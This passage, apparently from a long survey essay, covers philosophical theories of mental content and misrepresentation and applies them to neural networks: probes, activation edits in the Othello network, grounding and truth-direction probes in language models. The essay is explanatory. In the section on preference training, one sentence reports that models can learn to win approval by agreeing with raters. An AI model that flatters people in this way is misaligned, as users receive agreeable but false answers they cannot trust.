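3. Folk psychology requires particular beliefs to cause particular thoughts and actions.
4. So if human memory works like such a network, folk psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues defend only this conditional conclusion, and thought it too early to say whether human memory does work that way.

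Some critics suggested that the network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) in its four middle units when it receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even on days when they didn't think about it, but the network has only one pattern at a time and loses it when the input changes. They say the belief can't be a lasting disposition to produce the pattern either, because the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

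Egan rejects the second step. She argues that a representation spread across many weights can still have effects. She compares it to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which plays a distinct role in genetics even if the chemical structure that realises it is of no special interest to biochemists. The comparison isn't perfect, because a gene has its own stretch of a chromosome, whereas the network's sixteen facts share the same weights. But she also mentions a very simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, that stores its representations in this overlapping way and can still gain or lose one without changing the others. Common sense seems to require only that someone could remove Clouseau's belief about the train, leave everything else alone, and ask whether he would still have suspected the butler.

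Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be seriously weakened if networks like theirs turned out to store facts separately in some hidden way. If they don't, mistakes also become harder to locate, because such a network can give a false answer without any single state inside it being false.

### Do basic minds have content?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that adults who can talk have beliefs with content. They deny content to what they call basic minds, which include those of animals and infants, and much of what adults do when they see, reach and grasp. Their argument, from *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), is roughly this:

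1. A state has content only if it has conditions for being true or accurate.
2. The states of basic minds vary with things in the world and have biological functions.
3. Neither of these gives a state conditions for being true or accurate, and nothing else in a basic mind does.
4. So basic minds have no content.

On their view, a frog's visual state is directed at prey without representing the prey as being any particular way, and content arises only with language and other shared practices.

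Millikan, Neander and Shea would all reject the third premise. Hutto and Myin allow that a frog's state has a function and can fail to perform it. But hearts can fail too, and a failing heart isn't wrong about anything, so they ask what makes the frog's failure different. The best answer is probably Shea's account of the rat that runs the wrong way because the wrong cells fire. The rat takes the route that would have led to food from the place those cells stand for, so we can predict exactly how it will go astray, but we can't predict a heart's failure in this way.

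Hutto and Myin could reply that the correspondence between cells and places explains all this, and that calling the rat's state false adds nothing.

### Egan's gloss

Egan takes a similar line about all of cognitive science. Her latest statement is Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. The argument for it goes as follows:

1. A full computational theory of vision describes the functions that the visual system computes, how it computes them, how neurons carry this out, and which states normally go with which features of the surroundings.
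2. This is enough to explain how people succeed in seeing.
3. None of it requires any state to have content about the outside world.
4. So that sort of content isn't part of the explanation.

Egan calls talk of what a state represents a gloss, an informal description that suits some purpose. Suppose a group of neurons normally fires when there is an edge in view. A scientist who says the group represents an edge can then sort its firings into accurate ones and mistakes, and so connect the neurons with what everyone recognises as seeing or failing to see. Egan is happy for scientists to talk this way, but she holds that states have accuracy conditions "only relative to a pragmatically motivated gloss".

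In a discussion below the summary, Egan applies this to the frog. A scientist may say that the frog's state means *fly*, *food* or *small, dark, moving thing*, depending on whether the scientist is explaining the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how it catches prey. Whether the frog is wrong about a pellet then also depends on what the scientist is explaining. The critic Egan is answering objects that she starts from an animal's ability to catch prey, and that to describe this ability is already to describe the animal in terms of content. Egan agrees that scientists describe what they want to explain in terms of content, but denies that their explanations must use those terms too.

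Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, doesn't think the frog example supports Egan's view. Even if we can't say exactly what a state represents, it may still represent something, and our interests needn't decide what. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but once it is part of a particular system, what it measures is fixed. Orlandi also suggests that Egan's computational descriptions work so well because the system really does operate on states with content.

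The one sort of content Egan allows into the theory itself is mathematical. If a mechanism adds, its states represent numbers in the sense that we can map them onto the numbers it adds. Facchin (2021) argues in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that these contents don't meet requirements that any theory of content should satisfy, such as that contents be determinate.

Calling content a gloss makes it sound more optional than it is. Once a scientist has said that the neurons represent edges, she doesn't get to decide whether a particular firing is a mistake, because that depends on whether there was an edge. Egan agrees that the normal connection between the neurons and edges helps to explain why people see what is there. On Shea's theory, a state gets its content from a connection that plays this explanatory role. So Egan and Shea disagree less about how vision works than about whether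 this connection counts as representation.

### Believing as being interpretable

While Egan asks what scientists need to say about a mind, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson ask what anyone needs in order to understand someone else. Their answer is called interpretationism.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with people. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics to predict a diver's path to the water. From the design stance, we assume that things will work as they should, and predict that a jogger's heart will beat faster on a hill. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to someone and predict that she will act rationally. For example, if Heddy is boarding up her windows and stocking up on food, we can explain her behavior by supposing she believes that a hurricane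 is coming, whereas we couldn't give a useful explanation using physics.

According to Dennett, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that are fairly easy to predict from the intentional stance but hard to predict from the physical or design stance. Heddy can have a belief about hurricanes without having a sentence about them stored in her brain. Her belief is real in roughly the way the equator is. The equator runs through the Congo even though there is no red line on the ground. Dennett accepts that a good enough chess computer also has beliefs, for example that its opponent won't give up a rook for a pawn.

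Davidson imagined having to work out a stranger's language using only what the stranger says and does. This is hard because the stranger's words depend on both what he means and what he believes. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have mistaken a ketch for a yawl. But if the light is good and he can see the masts, he more likely uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch, and has made no mistake about the boat.

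Davidson concluded that an interpreter must follow a principle of charity, and assume that the other person is mostly right and mostly consistent. Otherwise she could explain any remark as a false belief, and would never learn what a single word meant. Together with interpretationism, this has a surprising result:

1. To have beliefs is to be interpretable as having them.
2. Nobody can interpret a person without taking most of his beliefs to be true and consistent.
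3. So nobody's beliefs can be mostly false or mostly inconsistent.

For Davidson, being mostly right is part of having beliefs at all, whereas on most other theories we first find out what someone believes and then ask whether it is true. Descartes's demon, on Davidson's view, could never deceive anyone about everything. People can still make ordinary mistakes. Someone can believe that the earth is flat, but only if he has many true beliefs about the earth, since otherwise it wouldn't be clear that he was thinking about the earth.

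The second premise is the most questionable. An interpreter can only assume that the stranger agrees with *her*, and she may be wrong too. Davidson replied that an interpreter who knew everything would also have to find most of the stranger's beliefs true. But charity may be the wrong principle. Richard Grandy suggested in 1973 that we should attribute the beliefs a person could be expected to have in his circumstances, whether or not they are true. If he grew up among people who blame every illness, storm and bad harvest on witches, we should expect him to have many false beliefs about their causes. This principle seems closer to what good interpreters do. It still requires people to be fairly rational, but it allows for many more false beliefs.

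Charity also creates a practical problem, because a researcher can't properly measure how consistent a person or language model is if she assumed consistency when attributing beliefs to them.

### When two interpretations fit

Suppose the sailor dies before anyone can ask him what he meant. One interpretation is that he falsely believed the boat was a yawl, and another is that he correctly believed it was a ketch. More evidence would normally settle the matter. But Davidson and Dennett both accept that two complete interpretations of someone might be equally good even given all the evidence, and that there would then be no fact about which was correct. If two such interpretations differed over what the sailor believed about the boat, there would be no fact about whether he had made a mistake.

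Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and Egan similarly compares attributing beliefs to measuring temperature. Orlandi finds it unclear what changing scales would mean for belief. The comparison certainly makes the difference between the sailor's two interpretations look more harmless than it is. A room at 20°C is also at 68°F, and the warmer of two rooms is the same on either scale, but the two interpretations differ on whether the sailor was right.

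How much this matters depends on how often rival interpretations fit equally well. If a person has talked, drawn and sailed for seventy years, few interpretations that differ over something as ordinary as a boat will fit everything they have done. Someone who thinks there must always be a right interpretation will want to look for it inside the sailor's head, but the theories of content that specify what to look for also disagree about some cases.

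### A lookup table in the head

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the intuitive appeal of interpretationism with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. We have no idea what is inside him, yet it seems natural to say he believes that tax returns are due on 15 April.

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that challenges this intuition. Its makers list every sensible conversation that could fit in, say, an hour, working out each reply by asking what a particular person would say. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation in the list that begins that way and prints the next line. It talks as well as a person for an hour, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If so, sensible behaviour isn't enough for having thoughts. Suppose doctors opened Rudolfo's head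 and found a much larger table of the same kind. Many people would take back what they said about his beliefs.

Dennett's test seems to lead to the opposite conclusion, that the machine has beliefs. From the design stance, we know that the machine will print the next line in its table, but we would have to read the table to know what that line is. From the intentional stance, we can predict the machine about as well as we can predict a person.

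One reply is that no such machine could exist. If there were only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 30 turns, the table would need 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't answer Block, who was asking what thinking is rather than what anyone could build, but it does show that sensible conversation is excellent evidence of a better process than looking up replies in a table. Interpretationists could also require that behaviour come from the right sort of process, but then whether someone has beliefs would depend partly on what is inside them, which interpretationists wanted to avoid.

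If one line in the table gives the wrong date for a tax return, we naturally blame whoever wrote that line. The machine seems to be wrong only in the sense that a misprinted calendar is wrong.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality fits this reaction. A calendar, a map or a written sentence is about something only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. People's thoughts are about things without anyone having to interpret them, so theirs is original. Searle argued in 1980 that no computer gets original intentionality just from running a program:

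1. A program only specifies what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
2. Thoughts have content.
3. Operating on symbols by their shapes isn't enough to give them content.
4. So running a program isn't enough for having thoughts.

Searle supported the third premise with a story. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters to those in the book and passes out the characters the book specifies. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers.

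According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, and he is only one part of it, along with the book and the boxes. Searle responded that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head, out in a field. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This response isn't decisive. A man who had never heard of chess could follow a chess program by hand and would beat most people without knowing that he was playing a game. To explain his moves, we would have to say how the program protected the queen, although he had no idea that there was a queen. Similarly, a man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether the process he carries out involves understanding. But the systems reply doesn't show that it does. The symbols would need to be about something, and theories of content disagree about what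 that takes. It is a further question whether training on text could give the symbols that content.

Dennett rejects Searle's distinction. In 1987 he described an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone puts in a quarter. If a metal slug of the same size puts it into that state, that is a mistake. The owner ships the machine to Panama, where a quarter-balboa coin of the same size and weight works just as well. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but an American quarter now causes a mistake, because what the machine's state means depends on what people use the machine for.

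Dennett thinks human beings are in the same position. Suppose that someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century has himself frozen inside a robot that will look after him until then. The robot may develop elaborate plans of its own, but Searle would have to say that their content derives from the man inside. Dennett follows the biologist Richard Dawkins in holding that people are themselves machines that evolved to preserve their genes, so he concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

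Searle's defenders can answer that the robot's passenger wanted something, whereas genes and natural selection don't want anything, so we can't have borrowed our intentionality from them. That seems right, but it doesn't restore the contrast Searle needs. It suggests instead that content can come from a history of selection or learning, as Millikan and Dretske thought, and nothing in that idea excludes machines. The remaining difference is who is harmed by an error. A slug in the drinks machine costs the owner a quarter and does the machine no harm, but a frog that keeps snapping at pellets will starve.

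## When an internal state of a machine represents something

If learning can give a state content, some machines may already have states with content, because training changes a network in response to its results. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's activations. They usually start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a network that translates between English and French. Researchers record the activations at one layer, use the probe to predict the input's language from them, and adjust the probe after each prediction. If the predictions become accurate, the activations carry information about the language.

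The amount of information that Y carries about X is

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X before we know Y, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If half the inputs are in French, the uncertainty about whether an input is in French is 1 bit. A probe that is right nine times out of ten on both French and non-French inputs leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activations must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about whether the input is in French.

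This figure doesn't measure whether the rest of the network uses the information. Baker and colleagues distinguish between carrying information, carrying information that would help with the system's goals, carrying it in a format that later stages can use, and using it. The signals that leave the retina carry useful information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before it can easily use that information. A rat's brain might carry easily readable information about the texture of a maze's walls, even though the texture doesn't help the rat find food. Information that is both helpful and easy to read may still go unused.

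A powerful probe might also work out something that the network itself could not. Researchers therefore prefer small linear probes, which do little more than take a weighted sum of the activations. Yetman compares this to a treasure hunt in which an adult can follow any clues that a child can. Similarly, if a small probe can extract information from the activations, the network can too, although it may not use that information.

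To test whether a network uses some information, researchers change the activations that carry it and see whether the network's performance changes. If removing information about parts of speech makes a network worse at identifying parts of speech, the network was using it. If performance stays the same, the result is less clear, because another part of the network may do the same job. An edit may also disturb more than the researchers intended, so they should check that probes for other properties still work afterwards.

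### Harding's three criteria

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

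Yetman accepts something close to the first two but rejects the third. Harding includes the third because, like Shea, she wants misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman objects that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if she holds it the wrong way round, while one whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will do fine if she stays on the highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation, yet nobody can know something false.

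These examples show that errors and failures can occur without each other, but they don't show that a state could represent something without any possibility of error. The second driver's map contains plenty of errors, which happen not to matter on her route. Knowledge is not a strong counterexample either, because someone who knows that it is raining has a belief that would have been false on a dry day. Yetman may be right that researchers can identify representations without testing separately for possible error, but no one could judge a state for accuracy if it could not be wrong.

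### A network that nearly follows a rule

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, try to say what it would be for part of a network to get its input wrong. They discuss a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike in this respect: either both match or neither does. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a "yes", and so do a star with a circle and a smile with a frown. Two diamonds and a smile with a frown get a "no". A simple algorithm solves this:

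1. Set B₁ to 1 if the first two pictures match, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if the second two match, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

A neural network can learn the task without anyone giving it these steps. To find out whether it follows them anyway, researchers look for something in the network that behaves as B₂ does. They might show it two smiling faces, then replace the relevant part of its activations with what would have been there if the faces had differed. If that part plays the role of B₂, the answer should flip. More generally, a network L implements an algorithm H if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's such that, for every edit i to the network and the corresponding edit ω(i) to the algorithm,

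τ(the result of running L with i) = the result of running H with ω(i)

So editing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then editing the algorithm. In one trained network, no group of nodes played the role of B₂ by itself. Geiger and another group of colleagues found B₂ only after rotating the axes along which they measured the activations, so that it corresponded to a pattern across many nodes. It is difficult to decide how much translation to allow, because if any translation will do, a network may implement far too many algorithms, and representations become as easy to find as a resemblance between a road and three saucepans.

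Suppose that a network follows the algorithm except for one pair of different faces, which puts it in the state that normally goes with matching faces, so that it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that it has misrepresented the faces as matching, but a critic could say that it perfectly follows a slightly different algorithm, in which B₂ is 1 if the faces match *or are that particular pair*. On that description, the network has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, with the pair of faces in place of the cow on a dark night.

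Geiger and colleagues offer two reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm. First, a larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, in which case the simpler algorithm describes what the network is being corrected towards. Second, simpler algorithms might just be better for predicting what networks will do. The first reason better supports the idea that the network's errors are real. If only the second applied, whether the network was wrong would depend on which description scientists found convenient, which is close to Egan's view that content is a gloss.

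### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, of the same general type as a language model, on millions of games. Each game was only a list of moves, such as E6 and B3, without the rules or any mention of a board.

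At its best, the network chose legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues then trained it again on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, so that many positions never appeared in its training. It still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary games, which a table of memorised games could not have done.

The researchers also trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. At first only non-linear probes could tell black, white and empty squares apart. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe works if it labels squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both colours, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in these terms.

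Nanda and colleagues then edited the activations by adding a list of numbers to them at each layer, chosen to turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine". The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The opening position illustrates what such an edit should do. White has discs on D4 and E5, Black has discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first.

| Board | Legal moves for Black |
|---|---|
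| As it really is | C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| With the disc on D4 changed from white to black | E6, F5, F6 |

If the edit works, the network should stop favouring C4 and D3 and start to favour F6, which is illegal in the real game.

There is a good case for calling the edited state false. The moves so far leave a white disc on D4, but the state represents a black one there, and this mismatch explains which illegal move the network will favour. Random damage would also cause illegal moves, but we couldn't predict which ones. We distinguished Shea's rat, which runs the wrong way when the wrong cells fire, from a failing heart on the same grounds.

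The state is false about the position that the moves and the rules together determine, even though there may never have been a board with discs on it. People who play chess in their heads keep track of a position determined in the same way. The example also counts against the view that the state represents only which moves are likely to come next. Changing one square removes two moves and adds a third, as the rules of Othello require. We should expect this if the network computes the moves from the board, whereas a mere list of likely moves would need three separate changes.

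The researchers caused this mistake, much as someone who stimulates a person's brain can make a green cube look yellow, so it isn't the network's own. An unprovoked error would be stronger evidence. Even at its best, the network chooses an illegal move about once in 10,000 turns. If probes showed that it represented the wrong board on those turns, and that its move would have been legal on that board, there would be little reason left to deny that it sometimes gets the position wrong.

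The network doesn't always rely on the board position to choose its move, though. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game it often computes its move before it computes the position. Yetman's explanation is that almost every empty square is a legal move by then. So a probe may read the position correctly from activations that play no part in choosing the move.

Othello is also unusually favourable to this kind of learning. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that a list of moves determines the whole position. A particular patient's temperature this afternoon, by contrast, can't be worked out from any amount of old text.

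### Predicting words or tracking the world

Theories that explain content by function require us to ask what function training has given a network. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's version of this idea to language models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This reinforces likely continuations, whether or not they are true.

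Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

But a system whose overall task is to predict words could still contain states whose function is to track the world. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, and it did this by tracking the board. Similarly, a language model continuing an essay by someone bad at geography might first represent the correct capital and then replace it with a likely mistake. The model's internal state would be true even though the sentence it produced was false, so we couldn't judge one by the other.

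Many language models go through a further stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores are used to adjust the model. Williams argues that this can give a model the task of producing true answers, because raters mark false answers down for being false. That seems right only when the raters can tell which answers are false. A rater who doesn't know the capital of Australia may prefer a confident "Sydney" to a hesitant "Canberra". Reynolds notes that models can learn to win approval by agreeing with people, and contrasts ratings with feedback from a program that checks a proof or runs a piece of code. Such a program can be incomplete or wrong, but flattery doesn't affect its results.

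Theories that don't rely on function may give other answers. If content comes from conscious experience, the network's states have content only if the network is conscious. If content comes from a state's role in inference, how the network's states lead to one another matters more than its history. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most theories appeal to the information a state carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. Probes provide evidence about the information, and edits provide evidence about the use. Neither idea seems to be enough alone, since information works well for perception but less well for concepts like democracy, and use often doesn't determine a single content.

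### Colours, dates and capitals

Structural theories of content look promising for language models because researchers keep finding that relations among a model's activations match relations in the world. Each activation is a list of numbers, so researchers treat it as a point in space and compare the distances between points. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three models that had learned only from text. Words for similar colours tended to produce nearby points, although the match was modest. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied two families of models and found directions in this space along which historical events lay roughly in order of date, and places in order of location.

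Williams warns against concluding too quickly that these models represent colours or dates. People use "navy" and "turquoise" in different contexts, and those patterns of use partly mirror how the colours look. A model might represent the patterns in the text and match the colours only as a side effect.

One of two things to establish is that the relations among the activations affect what the model does. If neurons varied slightly in hue, and the variations happened to match something in the world, the match would hardly matter unless something in the brain responded to hue. Jack Merullo and colleagues found some evidence that relations do matter in language models. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, certain layers added a particular list of numbers to the activation for "Poland". The researchers extracted this list and added it to activations for other countries.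 This tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

The other explanation is that the model succeeds because its activations match the world and not just the text. Williams suggests altering the activations to fit the real capitals better, then altering them to fit the usual word pairings better, and seeing which change improves performance more. This can work only where the real capital differs from the city usually paired with the country in text. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

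Nobody in Williams's survey has run this comparison. The closest experiment is by Yida Chen and colleagues, who shifted two models' activations for cities away from values that matched the cities' actual coordinates. The models' answers about which countries the cities were in became much less accurate. This suggests that the models were using something connected with location, but it might still have been a pattern in the text. Chen and colleagues also marked the answers by whether they were true. The models had been trained only to predict words, so by Williams's standard they succeeded when they gave a probable answer, whether or not it was true.

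### The octopus and the coconut

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It can't see either island, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Its replies may be convincing, but Bender and Koller think that when the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus has no idea what she is talking about, because it has never had anything to connect the word with.

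Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that speakers don't need to have met what they talk about, just as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognise them. Words have histories that tie them to things, and someone who picks up a word can inherit the connection. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory-deprivation chamber with only a screen of text, and argue that his words still refer to things outside.

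This reply is strong when applied to words, so a language model that writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has probably written something false. But a misprinted calendar also contains false words without having any false inner states. To show that a model has false inner states, we also need to know that it is more like Izzy than like the calendar. Inherited reference doesn't show this, but evidence like the edits to the Othello network can at least help.

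Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish several kinds of grounding, the general name for whatever connects symbols to what they are about, rather than give a simple yes or no. On their view, a system that lacks sight and touch may still be able to refer. Their account of content draws on function, so it allows for misrepresentation. Williams notes that they too think the kind of training affects what a model's task is.

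Perhaps the octopus could also pick up information about coconuts indirectly, since people on islands with coconuts mention them more. A large obstacle, according to Williams, is that people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, imaginary or false. The thought experiment seems most convincing about facts that leave no trace in the messages, and less convincing about structure that the messages preserve, since the Othello network recovered a board from moves alone.

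### Being wrong and finding out

Suppose the last coconut on the island rots and nobody mentions it. Neither Izzy nor the octopus can find out, even if only Izzy can refer to coconuts. Reynolds uses this case to distinguish having content from being able to detect and repair new errors, an ability he calls corrective control.

A laboratory might report "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" after measuring the sample with a calibrated instrument, and a language model might write the same sentence because such numbers are common in reports of this kind. The sentence means the same thing in both cases and is true under the same conditions. But the laboratory can discover a mistake by measuring the sample again, while nothing about the sample can affect what the model writes.

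Corrective control belongs to what Reynolds calls an arrangement: a model together with any records, tools, sensors and people that can currently affect its output. It requires that

- relevant facts reach the arrangement,
- the arrangement can register that its output doesn't fit them,
- the check doesn't simply repeat the original error,
- the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response, and
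- the arrangement can improve its output in time.

A thermometer might have a separate monitor that correctly warns when its readings drift. If everybody ignores the warnings, the arrangement meets the first four conditions but not the last.

A model without such connections can still benefit from old corrections, because the text it learned from includes the work of people who measured things, found mistakes and fixed them. Reynolds adds that these corrections must have aimed at the truth. A model that learned from propaganda would also inherit corrections, but they would have brought the text closer to the party line. In either case, once training is over, a new fact can't reach the model unless someone or something supplies it. A user may point out an error and get a better answer, but unless something carries the correction over, the next conversation starts with the same weights and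 possibly the same error.

Reynolds predicts from this that access to medical records will help a model with questions that the records answer, but not with questions that require a new measurement of a patient. If the records helped equally with both, that would count against his distinctions. He proposes this as an experiment and doesn't report running it on real systems.

A thinker can be wrong without being able to correct the mistake. A prisoner in a windowless cell, for example, can falsely believe that it is raining and have no way to check. But correction matters to one of the reasons for saying that a network has misrepresented a pair of faces, which was that a larger system tends to correct its mistakes. Many networks are no longer corrected once training ends. On Dretske's theory they can still misrepresent, since the stable boy's thought about the cow is false even when his teacher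 is no longer there to correct him.

### Attitudes without a verdict on minds

Even if a network's state has content, it might not be a belief. Chalmers points out that knowing which concepts are active in a system doesn't tell us which proposition it represents, because "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" involve the same two concepts. Even if we know the proposition, we may not know whether the system believes it. A system that represents a bank as often refusing loans to a certain group might be describing what the bank does or aiming to make it happen.

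Many people deny that machines have beliefs or desires because they deny that machines have minds. Chalmers proposes to set that dispute aside by using *generalized propositional attitudes*, which include states that play some of the roles of beliefs and desires but don't require a mind. Their contents needn't be like those of sentences, so a mouse's inner map can count. A thermostat's states can count too, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. We can call the belief-like states quasi-beliefs. The Othello network then has quasi-beliefs about which discs are on which squares, and editing the network can give it a false quasi-belief.

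Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logger", which would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Current methods are far from this. Researchers have to train a probe for a particular proposition, so it can't reveal one that nobody thought to look for. To train it, they also need to know when the proposition is true. Probes tend to find states like beliefs rather than goals.

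Chalmers can accept that if thermostats have quasi-beliefs, having them is no great achievement, because he introduced quasi-beliefs to explain and predict what systems do, not to show that they think. He treats whether any machine has real beliefs as a separate question, and suspects that it is partly a dispute about words, because "belief" may stand for several different things. His proposal lets researchers ask whether a machine's states are true or consistent before anyone settles whether it has a mind. They still need to know what those states represent, because a quasi-belief with no definite content couldn't be false.

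## Tests for truth inside language models

Language models sometimes produce false statements worded with complete confidence. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* describes reading a model's beliefs directly from its internal states as one possible remedy. If part of a model's activations marked sentences as true or false, engineers could compare that mark with the model's output. Researchers have mostly used probes to look for such a mark.

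### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers usually collect a thousand or more sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label each true or false. They run the model on each sentence and record an activation at one layer, normally at the final full stop. The model passes information only from earlier words to later ones, so an activation in the middle of a sentence can't reflect how the sentence ends.

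Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard linear probe:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation for one sentence, μ is the average activation over the training sentences, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot means the probe multiplies each number in h − μ by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number p between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts w to make p high for sentences labelled true and low for the rest.

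Suppose activations had only two numbers and w were (2, −1). If a sentence's activation differed from the average by (1, 0.5), the total would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82. If it differed by (−1, 0.5), the total would be −2.5, and p would be about 0.08. The activations in the model that Poulis and colleagues study most closely have 4,096 numbers, but the calculation is the same. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and p rises as an activation moves along it. If the activations of true and false sentences lie towards opposite ends of this direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

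Researchers score the probe on sentences they kept out of its training. Some report the percentage it classifies correctly. Poulis and colleagues report the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher p than a randomly chosen false one. If two true sentences get 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.1, the true sentence has the higher p in three of the four true-false pairs, so the score is 0.75. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. A score of 0 means every false sentence got a higher p than every true one, so the probe separates them perfectly but the wrong way round.

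### Three things a high reading could mean

A probe that gives "Paris is in France" a high p may be detecting that the sentence is true. It may instead be detecting that the model takes the sentence to be true, meaning that the rest of the network treats it as true when working out what to write. Or it may be detecting that people commonly say such things. The three usually go together, but they come apart in cases like these:

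| Sentence | Truth | What the model takes to be true | What people commonly say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | High | High | High |
| Bats are blind | Low | Low, if the model has learned better | High |
| Kraków is the capital of Poland (after a move that nobody reported) | High | Low | Low |

No probe could give the right reading for Kraków, because the model would have received no information about the move. A probe can detect truth only through information the model has picked up from text. If the rest of the network doesn't use that information, what is true can still differ from what the model treats as true. A higher probe score can't show which of the two the probe is detecting.

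### Searching by consistency alone

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a truth direction without labels. Labels record what the labelers know, so a probe trained on them might learn to predict what the labelers would say. Burns and colleagues instead relied on the logical fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

They turned each question into a pair of texts, one answering it "yes" and the other "no". They adjusted the activations so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word a text ended with. If p⁺ is the probe's output for "yes" and p⁻ its output for "no", training minimises the average over all the questions of

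(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, since coherent credences in a statement and its negation must. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would incur no penalty from this part, so the second part penalises uncertainty. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a total penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 have a penalty of 1.45. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a penalty of 0.01, so the formula can't determine which end of the direction means "true".

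The method often found directions that separated right answers from wrong ones, but features other than truth pass the same test. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, mention being true in some other possible world, being believed by most Westerners, and being both true and easy to verify. Being true in 1900 would also pass. For almost any question about capitals or kings, exactly one of "yes" and "no" was right in 1900, so a probe that detected which answer was right then could have almost no penalty.

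### Labels and the word "not"

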